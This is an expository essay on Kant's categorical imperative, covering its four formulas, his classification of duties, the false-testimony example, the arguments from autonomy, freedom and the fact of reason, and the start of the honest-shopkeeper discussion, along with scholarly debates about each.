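# Kant's Categorical Imperative and the Place of One's Own Benefit

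## The terms and the formulas

The Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that every moral requirement rests on a single principle of reason, which he called the categorical imperative. The principle applies to all rational beings, whatever they happen to want. On Kant's account, someone who makes a lying promise to get out of trouble therefore acts both wrongly and irrationally, even if the lie leaves him better off. Earlier philosophers had also connected morality to reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Thomas Hobbes took moral rules to be rational means of satisfying one's desires, while John Locke took them to be external standards that reason can discover. Kant instead held that the moral law comes from the rational will of the person who has to obey it.

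Kant first set out this view at length in a short book of 1785, the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*. In the preface he describes its task as the "search for and establishment of the supreme principle of morality" (4:392). The search takes up the first two of the book's three sections, where he analyses ordinary ideas about duty and works back to the principle behind them. This analysis alone leaves open the possibility that morality is an illusion, so in the last section he tries to establish the principle by showing that it binds us.

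A reference such as 4:421 means page 421 of volume 4 in the Academy edition, the standard German edition of Kant's works. Most translations print these numbers in the margin. The later books that matter most for his ethics are *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788, volume 5), *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793, volume 6) and *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797–98, also volume 6). The second part of *The Metaphysics of Morals*, the Doctrine of Virtue, sets out his system of duties to oneself and to others in detail.

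### Will, duty and inclination

Kant starts from the good will, which he calls the only thing good without limitation (4:393). Intelligence, courage, money and health are worth having, but each can make a bad person worse, and a cool head makes a villain more dangerous. Kant says happiness also tends to make people arrogant when they lack a good will to correct it. A good will is roughly a commitment to do what morality requires, above everything else. Its goodness does not depend on success. Someone who does everything he can to save a drowning child but fails has willed just as well as someone who succeeds (4:394).

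Human beings also have desires that can conflict with this commitment, so they experience morality as a constraint. Kant calls this constraint duty and defines it as the necessity of an action from respect for the law (4:400). A being whose will always followed the law, such as God, would act in the same way but have no duties (4:414).

An inclination is a standing desire or liking that a person happens to have, such as a taste for wine. Kant also counts sympathy as an inclination, on the same footing as the love of honour (4:398). An action can agree with duty and still be done from inclination, but Kant reserves moral worth, the credit that an action earns, for actions done from duty. The rightness of an action is therefore a separate question from its moral worth.

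Kant uses "happiness" to mean the satisfaction of all one's inclinations taken together (4:399, 4:405). Self-love is the principle of acting for one's own happiness or advantage, which covers more than everyday selfishness. Kant even classes theories that base morality on sympathy with those that base it on happiness, because he thinks anything that engages our feelings promises to add to our own well-being (4:442n).

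The last basic term is maxim, the principle on which a person actually acts (4:400n, 4:421n). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its full form as "I will do A in circumstances C in order to achieve E", which states an action, a type of circumstance and an end. An everyday example is "I will take the stairs whenever I am going up four floors or fewer, in order to keep fit." A colleague on the same staircase may have a different maxim, such as to take the stairs whenever her manager is waiting for the lift, in order to avoid him. An observer would see both people doing the same thing, but Kant's moral principle applies to the maxim each is acting on, so he needs the circumstances and the end as well as the action.

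A maxim is subjective in the sense that it belongs to the person who adopts it. Kant contrasts it with a practical law, a principle valid for every rational being.

### Hypothetical and categorical imperatives

Because people do not always do what reason requires, its requirements take the form of an "ought". Kant calls these commands imperatives and divides them into two kinds (4:414).

A hypothetical imperative applies to someone only because he has willed some end. A person must draw two arcs from a line's endpoints to cut it in half by a reliable method (4:417), but only if he means to divide the line. The underlying principle is that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within his power, so far as reason governs what he does. Willing an end is more than wanting it. A person who merely fancies a sandwich commits no error of reason by staying at home, but a person who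 has resolved to get one and will not take the only available way of getting it does. The imperative applies whether or not the end is good. Kant observes that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are of equal worth as instructions, since each achieves its purpose (4:415).

A categorical imperative applies whatever ends one has. Kant illustrates this with two versions of the prohibition on lying (4:441). "I ought not to lie, if I want to keep my good name" is hypothetical, so a liar can disregard it if he does not care about his name or is certain that nobody will find out. "I ought not to lie, even if it brought me no disgrace at all" is categorical, and neither reason exempts him from it.

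Kant classes advice on becoming happy as hypothetical, even though he thinks every human being has happiness as an end by natural necessity (4:415). A person ought to save for old age, for example, only because saving is a means to his happiness (4:416). The advice applies widely because everyone shares this end, but its force still comes entirely from each person's desire to be happy. This is so even if a person may be unable to give up that desire, though he can stop wanting to divide a line.

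Kant adds that advice about happiness can hardly command at all (4:418), because nobody can say with certainty what would make him happy over his whole life. Wealth might bring him worry and envy, greater insight might only show him evils he had been spared from seeing, a long life might turn out to be a long misery, and perfect health might tempt him into excesses that a weak constitution had prevented. To be certain, he would need to know everything. He can only follow advice drawn from experience, about diet, thrift, politeness and restraint, which promotes well-being on average. Kant calls such advice "counsels of prudence" to distinguish it from rules of skill, like the one about the arcs, and from the commands of morality (4:416).

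The advice would be hypothetical even if happiness were not vague. Kant says that if we could specify the means to happiness with certainty, the resulting imperative would work just like a rule of skill (4:419). It would be precise but still conditional. So on his view, better knowledge of what makes people happy would never turn self-interest into a source of moral duty.

### The four formulas

Kant says there is only one categorical imperative, and then words it in several ways. Duindam (2023), in *On the Singularity of the Categorical Imperative*, counts six versions, two of which illustrate others and one of which some readers treat as a rewording. Four matter for the cases:

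- The universal law formula: act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law (4:421).
- The humanity formula: treat humanity, in yourself as in anyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means (4:429).
- The autonomy formula: act only on maxims through which your will could at the same time give law to all rational beings (4:431–432).
- The realm-of-ends formula: act as a law-making member of a community in which every rational being counts as an end (4:438–439).

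Under the universal law formula, an agent asks whether he could will his maxim together with a world in which everyone acts on it. Kant also offers a variant with "law of nature" in place of "law" (4:421), which makes the world easier to picture, because people there would act on the maxim as regularly as stones fall. An agent could will the maxim about taking the stairs to keep fit together with such a world, so acting on it is permissible.

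According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who find Kant's views attractive do so because of the humanity formula. "Humanity" here means a rational capacity, not the human species, so a rational being from another planet would have it too. Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*, describes it as the capacity to act on rational principles and to set ends independently of inclination.

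An ordinary end is something a person wants to bring about, such as losing weight, and it matters because he wants it. An end in itself has a worth that does not depend on anyone's wanting it, and this worth limits what people may do to it. Kant also puts the contrast in terms of price and dignity (4:434). A thing with a price can be exchanged for an equivalent, while a being with dignity has no equivalent.

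An end can act as a limit on what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with self-preservation, a comparison it takes from the Kant scholar Christine Korsgaard. People usually pursue self-preservation by avoiding threats to their lives, for example by not picking fights with gangsters, rather than by actively trying to produce their own survival. Humanity limits action in much the same way. It is also an end to further, somewhat as a person whose end is to be a pianist furthers it by playing. The duties to develop one's own abilities and to help other people with their projects both draw on this more active sense.

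The words "in yourself" mean that the humanity formula protects a person's own capacity to set ends and act on reasons. This capacity is distinct from his benefit in the sense of happiness, which lies in the satisfaction of his inclinations. Someone who sold himself into slavery in return for a comfortable life might satisfy more of his inclinations than before, but he would give up his standing as a person. Kant can therefore refuse to base morality on self-interest and still hold that each of us owes something to himself.

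Kant does not object to people using one another, only to their using one another "merely" as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a taxi driver, whom a passenger uses to get across town much as a rider uses a horse. Unlike the horse, the driver has chosen this work and can agree to give the ride for a set price, so both people get something they want. *Treating Persons as Means*, an entry in the same encyclopedia, points out that waiters and customers, or professors and students, use each other just as innocently. But a passenger who has no money and plans to run off at the traffic lights uses the driver merely as a means, because the driver has agreed to a paid trip and the plan works only if the driver does not know about it.

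The exact role of consent is less clear, because Kant says so little about it. Kleingeld argues that actual consent is what matters, and that the user must make his use of the other person depend on it as a matter of principle. She cites a lecture Kant gave while writing the *Groundwork*, in which he said of a servant under contract that he "must also will it". On her reading, a passenger who happens to find the driver willing, but would otherwise have forced him at gunpoint, does not meet this requirement. She leaves the use of oneself for separate treatment, since it is not obvious in what sense a person can give or refuse consent to himself. The same difficulty arises for every duty to oneself.

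The formula also has a positive requirement, to treat people as ends. A driver who passes a stranded motorist does not use the motorist at all, and so does not use him merely as a means, but may still have failed to treat him as an end.

Kant's autonomy formula presents the person as author of the law. He says earlier moralists saw that duty binds people to laws but never thought that the laws might be their own (4:432). If a law comes from somewhere else, people need some interest in obeying it, such as a reward or the fear of punishment, and it binds them only if they have that interest. Kant calls this heteronomy. A will is autonomous when it is subject only to laws that it gives itself through its own reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference by comparing a country whose citizens make its laws with a country under occupation. A person who simply does as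 he pleases is not autonomous in this sense, because his rule comes from his inclinations.

The realm of ends is a union of all such lawmakers, rational beings who live under common laws that each of them also makes (4:433). Kant admits that it is only an ideal. It contains its members as ends in themselves, and also the private ends that each of them sets, so far as these fit into one system. Personal projects and the pursuit of one's own happiness have a place in it, on terms that every other member could also lay down.

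### Four kinds of duty

Kant illustrates the principle with four examples, which he sorts by two distinctions (4:421). The first is between perfect and imperfect duties. A perfect duty allows no exception in favour of inclination, while an imperfect duty requires one to adopt an end but leaves room for choice in how, and how much, one serves it. For example, a person may never make a lying promise, but he may decide whom to help and when. The second distinction is between duties to oneself and duties to others, and it depends on whom one owes the duty to. If someone promises a friend to stop smoking, the duty concerns his own health, but he owes it to the friend.

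| | To oneself | To others |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Not to kill oneself in order to escape a life that promises more pain than pleasure | Not to borrow money on a promise to repay that one knows one will not keep |
| Imperfect | To develop one's talents instead of living only for enjoyment | To help people in need when one is well off oneself |

Kant discusses the examples twice, first under the universal law formula (4:421–424) and then under the humanity formula (4:429–430). Under the first, a maxim contrary to perfect duty cannot be thought of as a universal law, whereas one contrary to imperfect duty can be thought of as a universal law but not willed as one. Under the second, the suicide and the false promiser use a person merely as a means, while the idler and the man who refuses help only fail to further humanity as an end.

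Kant says in a footnote that this division is provisional and that he is saving the proper one for a later book (4:421n). He also notes that he is departing from the usage of the schools. Writers in the tradition of the jurist Samuel Pufendorf (1632–1694) had called a duty perfect when others could enforce it, which would leave no perfect duties to oneself. Enforcement is not part of Kant's definition, so he can treat the ban on suicide as just as strict as the ban on lying promises.

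Kant also recognises indirect duties, which are duties to do something because it helps one fulfil one's other duties. His main example is securing one's own happiness (4:399).

### One law or several

After setting out the formulas, Kant says that they are at bottom "only so many formulas of precisely the same law" (4:436). He explains that they differ in how close they bring the law to intuition and feeling. The universal law formula gives the form of a moral maxim, which is its universality, and the humanity formula gives its matter, which is the end it has to respect. The idea of a realm of ends brings all such maxims into one system. Kant does not say in what sense such differently worded formulas could be the same law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three possibilities.

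The formulas might have the same meaning, or at least express the same principle. Duindam defends a version of this view by substituting Kant's own definitions into the humanity formula. "Humanity" is rational nature, and rational nature is the capacity to act on principles. To treat something as an end in itself is to let it limit all one's maxims. The formula then requires acting only on maxims that could serve as laws for beings with that capacity, oneself included, which is very close to the universal law formula. Duindam holds that the remaining difference concerns motivation, since the thought of using someone moves people more readily than the thought of a universal law. Mariña (2025), in *The Deep Structure of the Moral Law*, also defends a common core, which she finds in the idea of autonomy. Critics doubt that any such translation captures everything in the humanity formula, or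 all the duties Kant draws from it. Duindam's last step, from respecting a capacity to acting on principles that could govern it, is the most open to question.

Another possibility is that each formula follows from the others. Kant does mostly present each new formula as following from the one before, but deriving the earlier formulas from the later ones is harder. To get from the humanity formula to the universal law formula, he would have to claim that humanity has absolute worth, and at this stage of the book he is supposed to be analysing the concept of duty without adding such substantial claims. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant, Immanuel (1724–1804)* (1998) treats that claim as the real foundation of the theory. On its account, the value of human freedom comes first, and acting on universal laws is the way to protect it.

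The most modest possibility is that the formulas always yield the same duties, whether or not they mean the same thing or follow from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most straightforward interpretation, and it is supported by the fact that Kant applies two of the formulas to the same four examples. But four examples cannot show that the formulas always agree, and Korsgaard holds that the humanity formula is the stricter of the two and gives different results in some cases.

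The grammar of Kant's sentence about how the formulas relate is in dispute. In some translations, any one of the formulas unites the other two in itself, while in others only one does. *How Are the Different Formulas of the Categorical Imperative Related?* (2015) argues that only the autonomy formula unites the others. It accepts that the formulas yield the same commands and prohibitions, and adds that only the realm-of-ends formula brings these into a system.

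In 1785 Kant recommends the universal law formula for judging actions and values the others for making the law vivid (4:436–437), but twelve years later, in the Doctrine of Virtue, he argues mostly from humanity. Allen Wood, in the notes to his translation of the *Groundwork*, finds that only the duty to help others rests there on anything like the universal law formula, while fifteen other ethical duties rest on the humanity formula. His count suggests that Kant found the humanity formula easier to use once he had a whole system of duties to justify. It does not refute the claim that the formulas always agree, since two principles can give the same verdicts even if one is much easier to argue from.

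## The demand for false testimony and why the command binds

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:30), Kant imagines a man who claims he cannot resist his lust when an opportunity arises. Kant asks what the man would do if he knew he would be hanged immediately afterwards on a gallows in front of the house. He would obviously find that he could control himself. Kant then supposes that the man's prince threatens to hang him at once unless he gives false testimony against an honourable person, whom the prince wants to destroy on a plausible pretext. The man may not dare to say what he would do, but Kant thinks he must admit that he could refuse, and that he judges this because he is aware that he ought to.

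In the first half of the example, the man's love of life outweighs his lust, so a person with no moral ideas would give the same answer. In the second half, his love of life counts in favour of lying. Refusing will bring him no later reward, because he will be dead, and it may not even save the other man, because the prince can look for another witness. If he ought to refuse anyway, something other than his own benefit must oblige him. Kant often uses lying as his example to make a general point of this kind. Timmermann (2025), in *Introduction*, calls truthfulness Kant's "go-to duty" and notes that he also uses it in discussing free will in the *Critique of Pure Reason*.

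The remorse the witness would feel if he lied may give him an interest in refusing, but it cannot be the source of his obligation. Against theories of this kind, Kant argues that a person feels remorse only if he already thinks he has done wrong (5:38), so the pain of a bad conscience presupposes the obligation. He makes a related point about gambling (5:37). A man who loses at cards may be annoyed with himself for being foolish, but a man who wins by cheating must despise himself, even though he is richer, because he is judging himself by a standard other than his own advantage.

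The witness might also refuse out of pity or pride. Kant admits that no example can rule out a hidden motive, and that a command which looks categorical might be advice about avoiding disgrace (4:419). So the story shows how the man thinks, but Kant needs arguments to show that he is right, and the main ones are in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*.

### From an unconditional command to universal law

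Kant derives the universal law formula in barely a page (4:420–421). We can't tell what a hypothetical imperative requires until we know the end it serves, but Kant thinks we can work out the content of a categorical imperative from the concept alone. It contains a law and the requirement that our maxims conform to it. The law cannot contain any condition, such as "if you want to be respected", because then it would bind only people who meet the condition. Without such conditions, Kant says, a maxim has nothing to conform to except the universality of law as such. He concludes that the universal law formula is the only categorical imperative.

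Kant had already argued similarly in the first section of the *Groundwork*, starting from the motive of duty. According to *About the Groundwork*, a person who acts from respect for duty has set aside every object she might want to bring about, so only the idea of conforming to universal law remains to guide her.

If this argument worked, anyone who accepted even one unconditional duty would also have to accept the universal law formula. The witness would have to ask whether he could will that everyone in his position testify falsely, and it would make no difference how much he himself stood to lose. (The lying promise is the better case for seeing how such a test runs.)

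Many critics think that Kant's last step leaves a gap. He moves from the claim that our maxims must conform to whatever laws are valid for everyone to the claim that we find out which maxims are allowed by asking whether we could will them as universal laws. A witness could accept the first claim and still believe that the valid law is "Everyone ought to preserve his own life at any cost." This law is universal and applies to people whatever they want. A utilitarian could also accept the first claim and think that everyone ought to do whatever produces the most happiness overall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, commentators such as the American philosopher Thomas E. Hill, Jr. have long noticed that Kant does not make the connection between the two claims clear.

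Mariña, in *Kant's Derivation of the Formula of the Categorical Imperative*, traces a debate about this gap. Bruce Aune and Allen Wood both drew attention to it, and Henry Allison later conceded that it is significant. According to Mariña, the concept of a categorical imperative gives us a rational but uninformative demand, whereas Kant needs one that can guide action.

In *Kant's arguments for his formula of universal law* (2006), the British philosopher Derek Parfit locates the mistake earlier in the argument. He argues that Kant conflates two features of a principle. A principle may apply to us whatever we desire, and it may be purely formal, meaning that it restricts only the structure of our maxims. Kant assumes that a principle with the first feature must have the second. But "Relieve suffering, whether or not you want to" has only the first, because it is unconditional but tells us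 to pursue a particular end. Reason might require us to have certain ends. If it does, Kant's definition of a categorical imperative as a command that makes no reference to an end leaves out the principles that require them.

Kant argues that a rule taken from some object we will to bring about binds us only "if or because one wills this object" (4:444), so he would ask why someone who does not care about relieving suffering is bound to relieve it. But this reply relies on his argument about autonomy and does not follow from the concept of an unconditional command alone. Without that argument, the derivation seems to establish only that a moral law must hold for everyone, whatever they want, which is less than Kant thought. Parfit himself does not reject the universal law formula, and thinks a revised version could support a contractualist ethics, in which the right principles are roughly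 those everyone could rationally accept.

### Humanity as an end in itself

Kant's argument for the humanity formula starts from the ends of action (4:427–429). Ordinary ends can support only hypothetical imperatives, so a categorical imperative needs an end in itself, which Kant looks for by elimination. He rules out the things we desire, because they would be worthless if nobody wanted or needed them. He also rules out our inclinations, and even says that every rational being must wish to be entirely free of them. (Eight years later, though, he wrote in the *Religion* (6:58) that inclinations are good in themselves and that trying to root them out would be futile and harmful.) Beings without reason have worth only as means, so only rational beings remain.

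Kant's argument by elimination depends on its list of candidates, and a utilitarian would say that he dismisses happiness too quickly. Kant also gives a more direct argument (4:429). Each human being necessarily thinks of his own existence as an end in itself, and every other rational being thinks of its own existence in the same way, on the same rational ground. So the principle that rational nature is an end in itself holds objectively, and does not merely describe how each person sees himself. Kant adds in a footnote that he is only postulating the claim about other rational beings for now, and will give the grounds for it in the last section.

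This argument begins with each person's regard for himself, but it does not appeal to self-interest. Each person values his existence as a rational being, which Kant has already distinguished from both his happiness and living as long as possible. If the witness had to keep as many rational beings alive as he could, lying might be his best choice, since the prince may well find someone else to testify, and then two men will die instead of one. But Kant says that we must think of an end in itself "only negatively", as something we must never act against (4:437). A witness who lies acts against the honourable man by using him to protect himself, while a witness who refuses acts against nobody, even if the prince then kills them both.

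Kant's examples of helping others and developing one's talents seem to treat humanity as something to promote, not only as a limit on how we may act. The Kant scholar Lewis White Beck thought this revealed a tension throughout Kant's moral philosophy. Trampota (2013), in *The Concept and Necessity of an End in Ethics*, thinks the two ideas belong to different stages of Kant's work. While Kant is looking for the supreme principle, he has to set aside every end we might produce, so humanity can appear only as a limit. When he later applies the principle to human beings, who always act for some end, he can say which ends they ought to adopt.

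The weakest point in the direct argument is the move from how people see themselves to what they are worth. Korsgaard has tried to strengthen it by starting from ordinary choices and asking what makes their objects good. Kahn, in *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, sets out her reasoning in steps, and his example of ordering a pizza makes them easier to follow:

1. When someone orders a pizza, he takes it to be objectively good that he should have it.
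2. The pizza is good only because someone wants it.
3. His wanting it is not enough, since people want many things that are bad for them, so it must also contribute to his happiness.
4. His happiness is good only if he has a morally good will.
5. It follows, Korsgaard thinks, that fully rational choice makes its objects good.
6. The power of rational choice is therefore the source of the value of everything else, and has value unconditionally.

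On this view, anyone who values anything is committed to valuing the capacity to set ends. If the witness values his own survival, he is therefore committed to valuing a capacity that the honourable man also has. If this is right, the witness's concern for himself would give him a reason to respect his victim.

Kahn accepts the first four steps for the sake of argument and attacks the last two. Suppose that the pizza is good because the person is hungry, will enjoy it and has not stolen it, and that a fully rational choice is one made when these conditions hold. The earlier steps don't establish whether the rationality of the choice makes the pizza good or the goodness of the pizza makes the choice rational. Against the last step, Kahn objects that even if rational choice does confer value, only its correct use does so, and people with the power of rational choice often misuse it. Korsgaard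 could answer that people need the power before they can use it well. Kahn replies that the power is then good only on the condition that they do use it well, so it is not good unconditionally.

The argument therefore does not show which choices are correct. Kahn points out that a religious believer could accept the first four steps and hold that a good will is one that follows God's commands. His other example is Harriet Smith in Jane Austen's *Emma*, who lets Emma Woodhouse make her decisions for her. By the same reasoning, a witness could believe that a good will obeys its prince. If Kahn is right, the argument fails at the point on which the false testimony case depends. His objection to the last step seems hard to avoid, because Korsgaard wants to show that we owe respect to everyone with the capacity, including people who choose badly. It is also unclear whether the argument extends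 to other people, since a witness might say that he values his own power of choice because it is his. Korsgaard needs him to value it because it is a power of rational choice, which Kant tried to establish by saying that everyone regards himself as an end on "the same rational ground".

Other interpreters think that the value of humanity should not depend on what valuing commits us to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes constructivists from realists. Constructivists hold that moral truths result from a procedure of deliberation or choice, so that nothing outside our shared reason has authority over us. Realists hold that rational nature has value in its own right and that the moral law specifies how to treat rational beings. Wood is a realist in this sense, although he too relies on Kant's argument that humanity is an end in itself. He agrees that rational beings make ordinary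 things good by choosing them, but thinks they could not give value to anything if they had none themselves. Rae Langton goes further and argues that humanity and the good will must have value independently of whether we rationally choose them.

The realist reading explains more directly what is wrong with the false testimony. The honourable man has a worth that the witness must respect, even if the witness has stopped valuing anything, including his own life. But this reading assumes the value that Korsgaard was trying to argue for, and it fits awkwardly with Kant's claim in the *Critique of Practical Reason* that we have to determine the concepts of good and evil after the moral law and by means of it (5:63). Constructivists have an easier time with that passage, but they have difficulty explaining why anyone should do his duty without saying that it is good to do it, an objection the Kant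 scholar Barbara Herman has pressed. They can reply that this amounts to asking why it is rational to be rational. The dispute is still open. Stephen Darwall argued in 2023 that for Kant obligation is only the "shadow" that good or reason-supported actions cast for beings who are not perfectly rational.

### Autonomy as the source of obligation

Kant's argument about autonomy concerns how any law can bind a person (4:431–433). The prince's order gives the witness a reason to lie only because he fears death. Kant thinks that every law from outside a person's will depends on an interest in this way, and that no such law could be supreme. If a person obeyed the moral law only because of some interest, he would need a further law governing when he may act on that interest (4:432), and that further law would be the real moral law. So if there is an unconditional command, it must come from the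 rational will of the person it binds.

A better authority than the prince would not explain why the command binds either. Some philosophers base morality on God's will, and Kant objects to both ways they could describe that will (4:443). If they call it good, they are using the moral concepts they were supposed to explain. If they leave goodness out, they are left with a being who wants glory and dominion and has frightening powers, and a morality founded on that would be the opposite of morality. Kant thinks better of theories based on a moral sense, such as that of the Scottish-Irish philosopher Francis Hutcheson (1694–1746), because they at least honour virtue for itself. But feelings differ in degree from person to person, so they cannot provide a common standard of good and evil (4:442).

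Kant is hardest on the theory that bases morality on one's own happiness. He says it puts the motives for virtue in the same class as the motives for vice and teaches us only to calculate better (4:442). For Kant, the fact that everybody wants happiness does not make it a better basis for morality than the other candidates, because each person wants their own happiness, and this does not give them a common aim (5:28). As an example, he recalls a remark attributed to King Francis I of France about the Emperor Charles V when both wanted Milan, that whatever his brother Charles wanted, he wanted too.

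A person who does his duty can still care about what he is doing. Kant distinguishes between acting *from* an interest and taking an interest in an action (4:413n). A witness who lies to save his life acts from an interest, because he cares about the action only for what it gets him. A witness who refuses to lie may also care deeply, but about the action itself and the principle behind it.

Reath (1994), in *Legislating the Moral Law*, notes that Kant considered it an important discovery that the rational will legislates the law to which it is subject. Being the author of the law against false testimony does not let the witness exempt himself from it, because the will that gives the law is practical reason, which works the same way in everyone, while his wish for an exemption comes from his fear of death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites work by Cureton from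 2025, the moral law has authority over a person because her own reason both makes it and carries it out. Hill offers a more modest reading, on which autonomy is mainly a feature of principles, and a principle is autonomous if it does not appeal to the interests of the people it binds. Hill takes Kant's complaint about earlier philosophers to be that they assumed every moral principle must appeal to some interest, and so ruled out from the start a morality that binds everyone.

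If the argument worked, it would explain why the witness cannot escape his duty by pointing to what he wants, and why the duty is not another order from someone more powerful than the prince. Its most doubtful premise is that a law from outside the will can bind a person only through an interest. Someone could hold that the honourable man's worth gives the witness a reason not to betray him, even if the witness has no interest in the matter and his own will is not the source of the law. Kant's realist interpreters say something close to this, treating autonomy as a way of thinking about principles whose real basis is the value of rational nature.

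The argument is also conditional, as Kant himself says. Anyone who takes morality to be real must accept autonomy as its principle, but morality might still be an illusion (4:445).

### The argument from freedom

In the last section of the *Groundwork*, Kant tries to remove this doubt by arguing from freedom to the moral law (4:446–455). A will is the kind of cause that rational beings have. It is free in a negative sense if it can act without outside causes determining it. But causes operate according to laws, so a free will cannot be lawless. It cannot follow laws of nature either, because then something else would be determining it. Kant concludes that a free will must be autonomous and that this amounts to following the universal law formula, so "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same" (4:447).

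Kant next argues that rational beings must think of themselves as free (4:448). If a person believed that an impulse had determined his judgement, he would not regard that judgement as his reason's own. The same holds when he decides what to do, since he can deliberate only on the assumption that the decision is up to him. Kant thinks this assumption is enough for practical purposes, because any laws that would bind a being who really was free also bind a being who can act only under the idea of its own freedom.

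At this point Kant raises an objection to his own argument (4:450). We seem to assume that we are free because we think we are under moral laws, and then to conclude that we are under moral laws because we are free. He answers that we can look at ourselves from two standpoints. We know ourselves through the senses as part of nature, where desires and other causes explain what we do. But we also find in ourselves a power of reason that produces ideas going beyond anything the senses supply, so we count ourselves as members of a "world of understanding". If we belonged only to that world, we would always act morally, and if we belonged only to the world of sense, we would always follow our desires. We belong to both, and Kant holds that the world of understanding is the ground of the world of sense and of its laws, so its law has authority over our desires and reaches us as an "ought" (4:453–454).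 He adds that even the worst scoundrel, when someone shows him examples of honesty and kindness, wishes he were like that too.

Few readers accept this argument. Kryluk, in *Gallows Pole*, quotes Allison's remark that there is "virtually unanimity that the attempt fails" but little agreement about what the argument is. One problem is that the gap in the derivation of the universal law formula returns here. Even if a free will needs some law of its own, it is unclear why that law could not be an ordinary principle of taking effective means to one's ends, a question raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Another problem is that having to think of oneself as free is not the same as being free. A third is that Kant says we can know nothing about the world of understanding except that reason gives the law there, so it is hard to see how he can know that this world has authority over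 the other. The idea of two worlds also makes wrongdoing hard to understand. If the witness's true self belongs to the world of understanding and his fear belongs to nature, then false testimony might seem to be something that happened to him, not something he did. Most interpreters deny that Kant meant this, and many now read the two worlds as two ways of thinking about one world.

Korsgaard defends a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the two worlds. As Kahn reports it, she says that even a person who believed that someone had programmed his every move would have to ignore this and decide what to do. To decide freely, he has to act on a principle of his own. We can ask why he adopted that principle, then why he adopted the one behind it, and so on. Korsgaard thinks the universal law formula ends this regress, because it requires only that the will choose some law, which a free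 will already does.

Kahn objects that if every free agent already follows the formula, nobody can violate it. Korsgaard largely concedes the point in her later book *The Sources of Normativity*. She says that the law a person chooses may cover only the desire of the moment, which makes him a "wanton", or his whole life, which makes him some sort of egoist, or all rational beings, and only this last kind is the moral law. A witness who lies on the principle of always protecting his own long-term interests would therefore count as acting on a law he has given himself. Freedom in this sense does not rule out self-interest as a person's highest principle, so Korsgaard has to rely on the value of humanity to do that.

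### The fact of reason

Three years after the *Groundwork*, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant reversed the argument. He kept the claim that freedom and the moral law imply each other, but now asked which of them we become aware of first (5:29–30). He answered that it must be the moral law, because we have no direct awareness of freedom and experience shows us only natural causes at work. Here he introduced the man with the two gallows, who finds out that he is free by recognising that he ought to refuse, and who would never have known it without the moral law.

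Immediately afterwards, Kant says that we can call our consciousness of the moral law a "fact of reason" (5:31). We cannot infer it from anything we knew before, such as our freedom, and we do not learn it through the senses. Kleingeld (2010), in *Moral consciousness and the 'fact of reason'*, denies that the new argument is circular. It starts from the man's awareness that he ought to refuse, which at this stage could still be an illusion. Through this awareness he learns that he is free. Since a free will is subject to the moral law, he can then conclude that the law really binds him.

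Critics have been harsh about this starting point. Kryluk quotes Hegel, who called Kant's idea of duty the "undigested lump left within the stomach" of his philosophy. Kleingeld collects modern verdicts, including "footstamping" from the Kant scholar Paul Guyer and "moralistic bluster" from Wood. They complain that Kant simply asserts what he had earlier tried to prove. The witness may be convinced that he ought to refuse, but he could be wrong. If he is, he also loses his grounds for believing that he could refuse.

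Some defenders reply that Kant never meant the fact of reason as a justification. Onora O'Neill and Paweł Łuków take it as an account of how ordinary people experience practical reason, which Kant adds to his main argument. Kleingeld considers this reading untenable, because Kant introduces the fact of reason first and only then concludes that pure reason can guide action. Other defenders point out that the Latin word *Factum* could mean either a fact or a deed in Kant's time. Marcus Willaschek takes it to mean a deed, so that the consciousness of the law is something reason does. Kleingeld combines the two meanings and takes the fact of reason to be a fact that reason has produced, just as "a painting of Rembrandt" can mean one that he painted.

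Kleingeld then tries to show that the argument does not depend on any particular moral opinions. Someone deciding what to do will ask which means would achieve his end, but if he is serious he can also ask whether the end is worth pursuing, and eventually whether he should act on his inclinations at all. He could not ask this last question if inclination were his only standard. So anyone who deliberates in this way already relies on a standard independent of inclination, which Kleingeld identifies with the moral law. If she is right, Kant does not need to assume that everyone agrees with the witness about false testimony, only that people make decisions and ask themselves for reasons.

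This is a clear improvement on a bare appeal to conscience, and it explains why the man with the two gallows matters to Kant's argument. To weigh lust against death, the man only has to compare what he wants, but in the second case he must ask whether wanting to live settles the question. However, a standard independent of inclination might still be one of Parfit's principles, such as a requirement to relieve suffering, so the universal law formula does not follow from this step alone. Kryluk defends the fact of reason as the starting point of a genuine proof, but he accepts that the proof is "weak" and does not find it wholly convincing. It assumes that morality is a credible form of knowledge and explains where that knowledge comes from. A witness who already believes he ought to refuse can use the proof to understand why his own death does not release him, but it is much less help to a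 witness who sincerely doubts that he has any such duty.

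## The honest shopkeeper and the place of motive

The witness threatened by the prince could lose everything by doing right. In ordinary life, doing one's duty usually requires a much smaller sacrifice, and sometimes it benefits the person who does it. Kant considers such cases early in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (4:397–399), where he describes three people who do what duty requires and asks why they do it.

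### Three people who do their duty

A shopkeeper serves customers who don't know what his goods are worth. He could overcharge them, but he sets one price for everyone, so a child buys as cheaply as anybody else. Kant accepts that duty requires this and that the customers get honest service, but he denies that it shows the shopkeeper is honest. A prudent trader in a busy market keeps his prices fair because his own advantage requires it, and we have no reason to suppose that this one also treats his customers equally out of affection for them. Kant concludes that he acted only out of self-interest.

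Kant regards this as an easy case because the shopkeeper does not like fair prices for their own sake and wants only what they bring him. It is harder to tell duty from inclination when a person likes doing what duty requires.

Almost everyone wants to stay alive, for example, and Kant thinks that staying alive is also a duty. Most people therefore conform to duty when they take anxious care of their lives, but they do not act *from* duty, and Kant says their care has no inner worth. He then imagines a strong-minded man who has lost all taste for life through misfortune and hopeless grief. The man is more indignant at his fate than crushed by it, and he wishes he were dead. If he keeps himself alive anyway, not from inclination or fear but from duty, his maxim has moral content.

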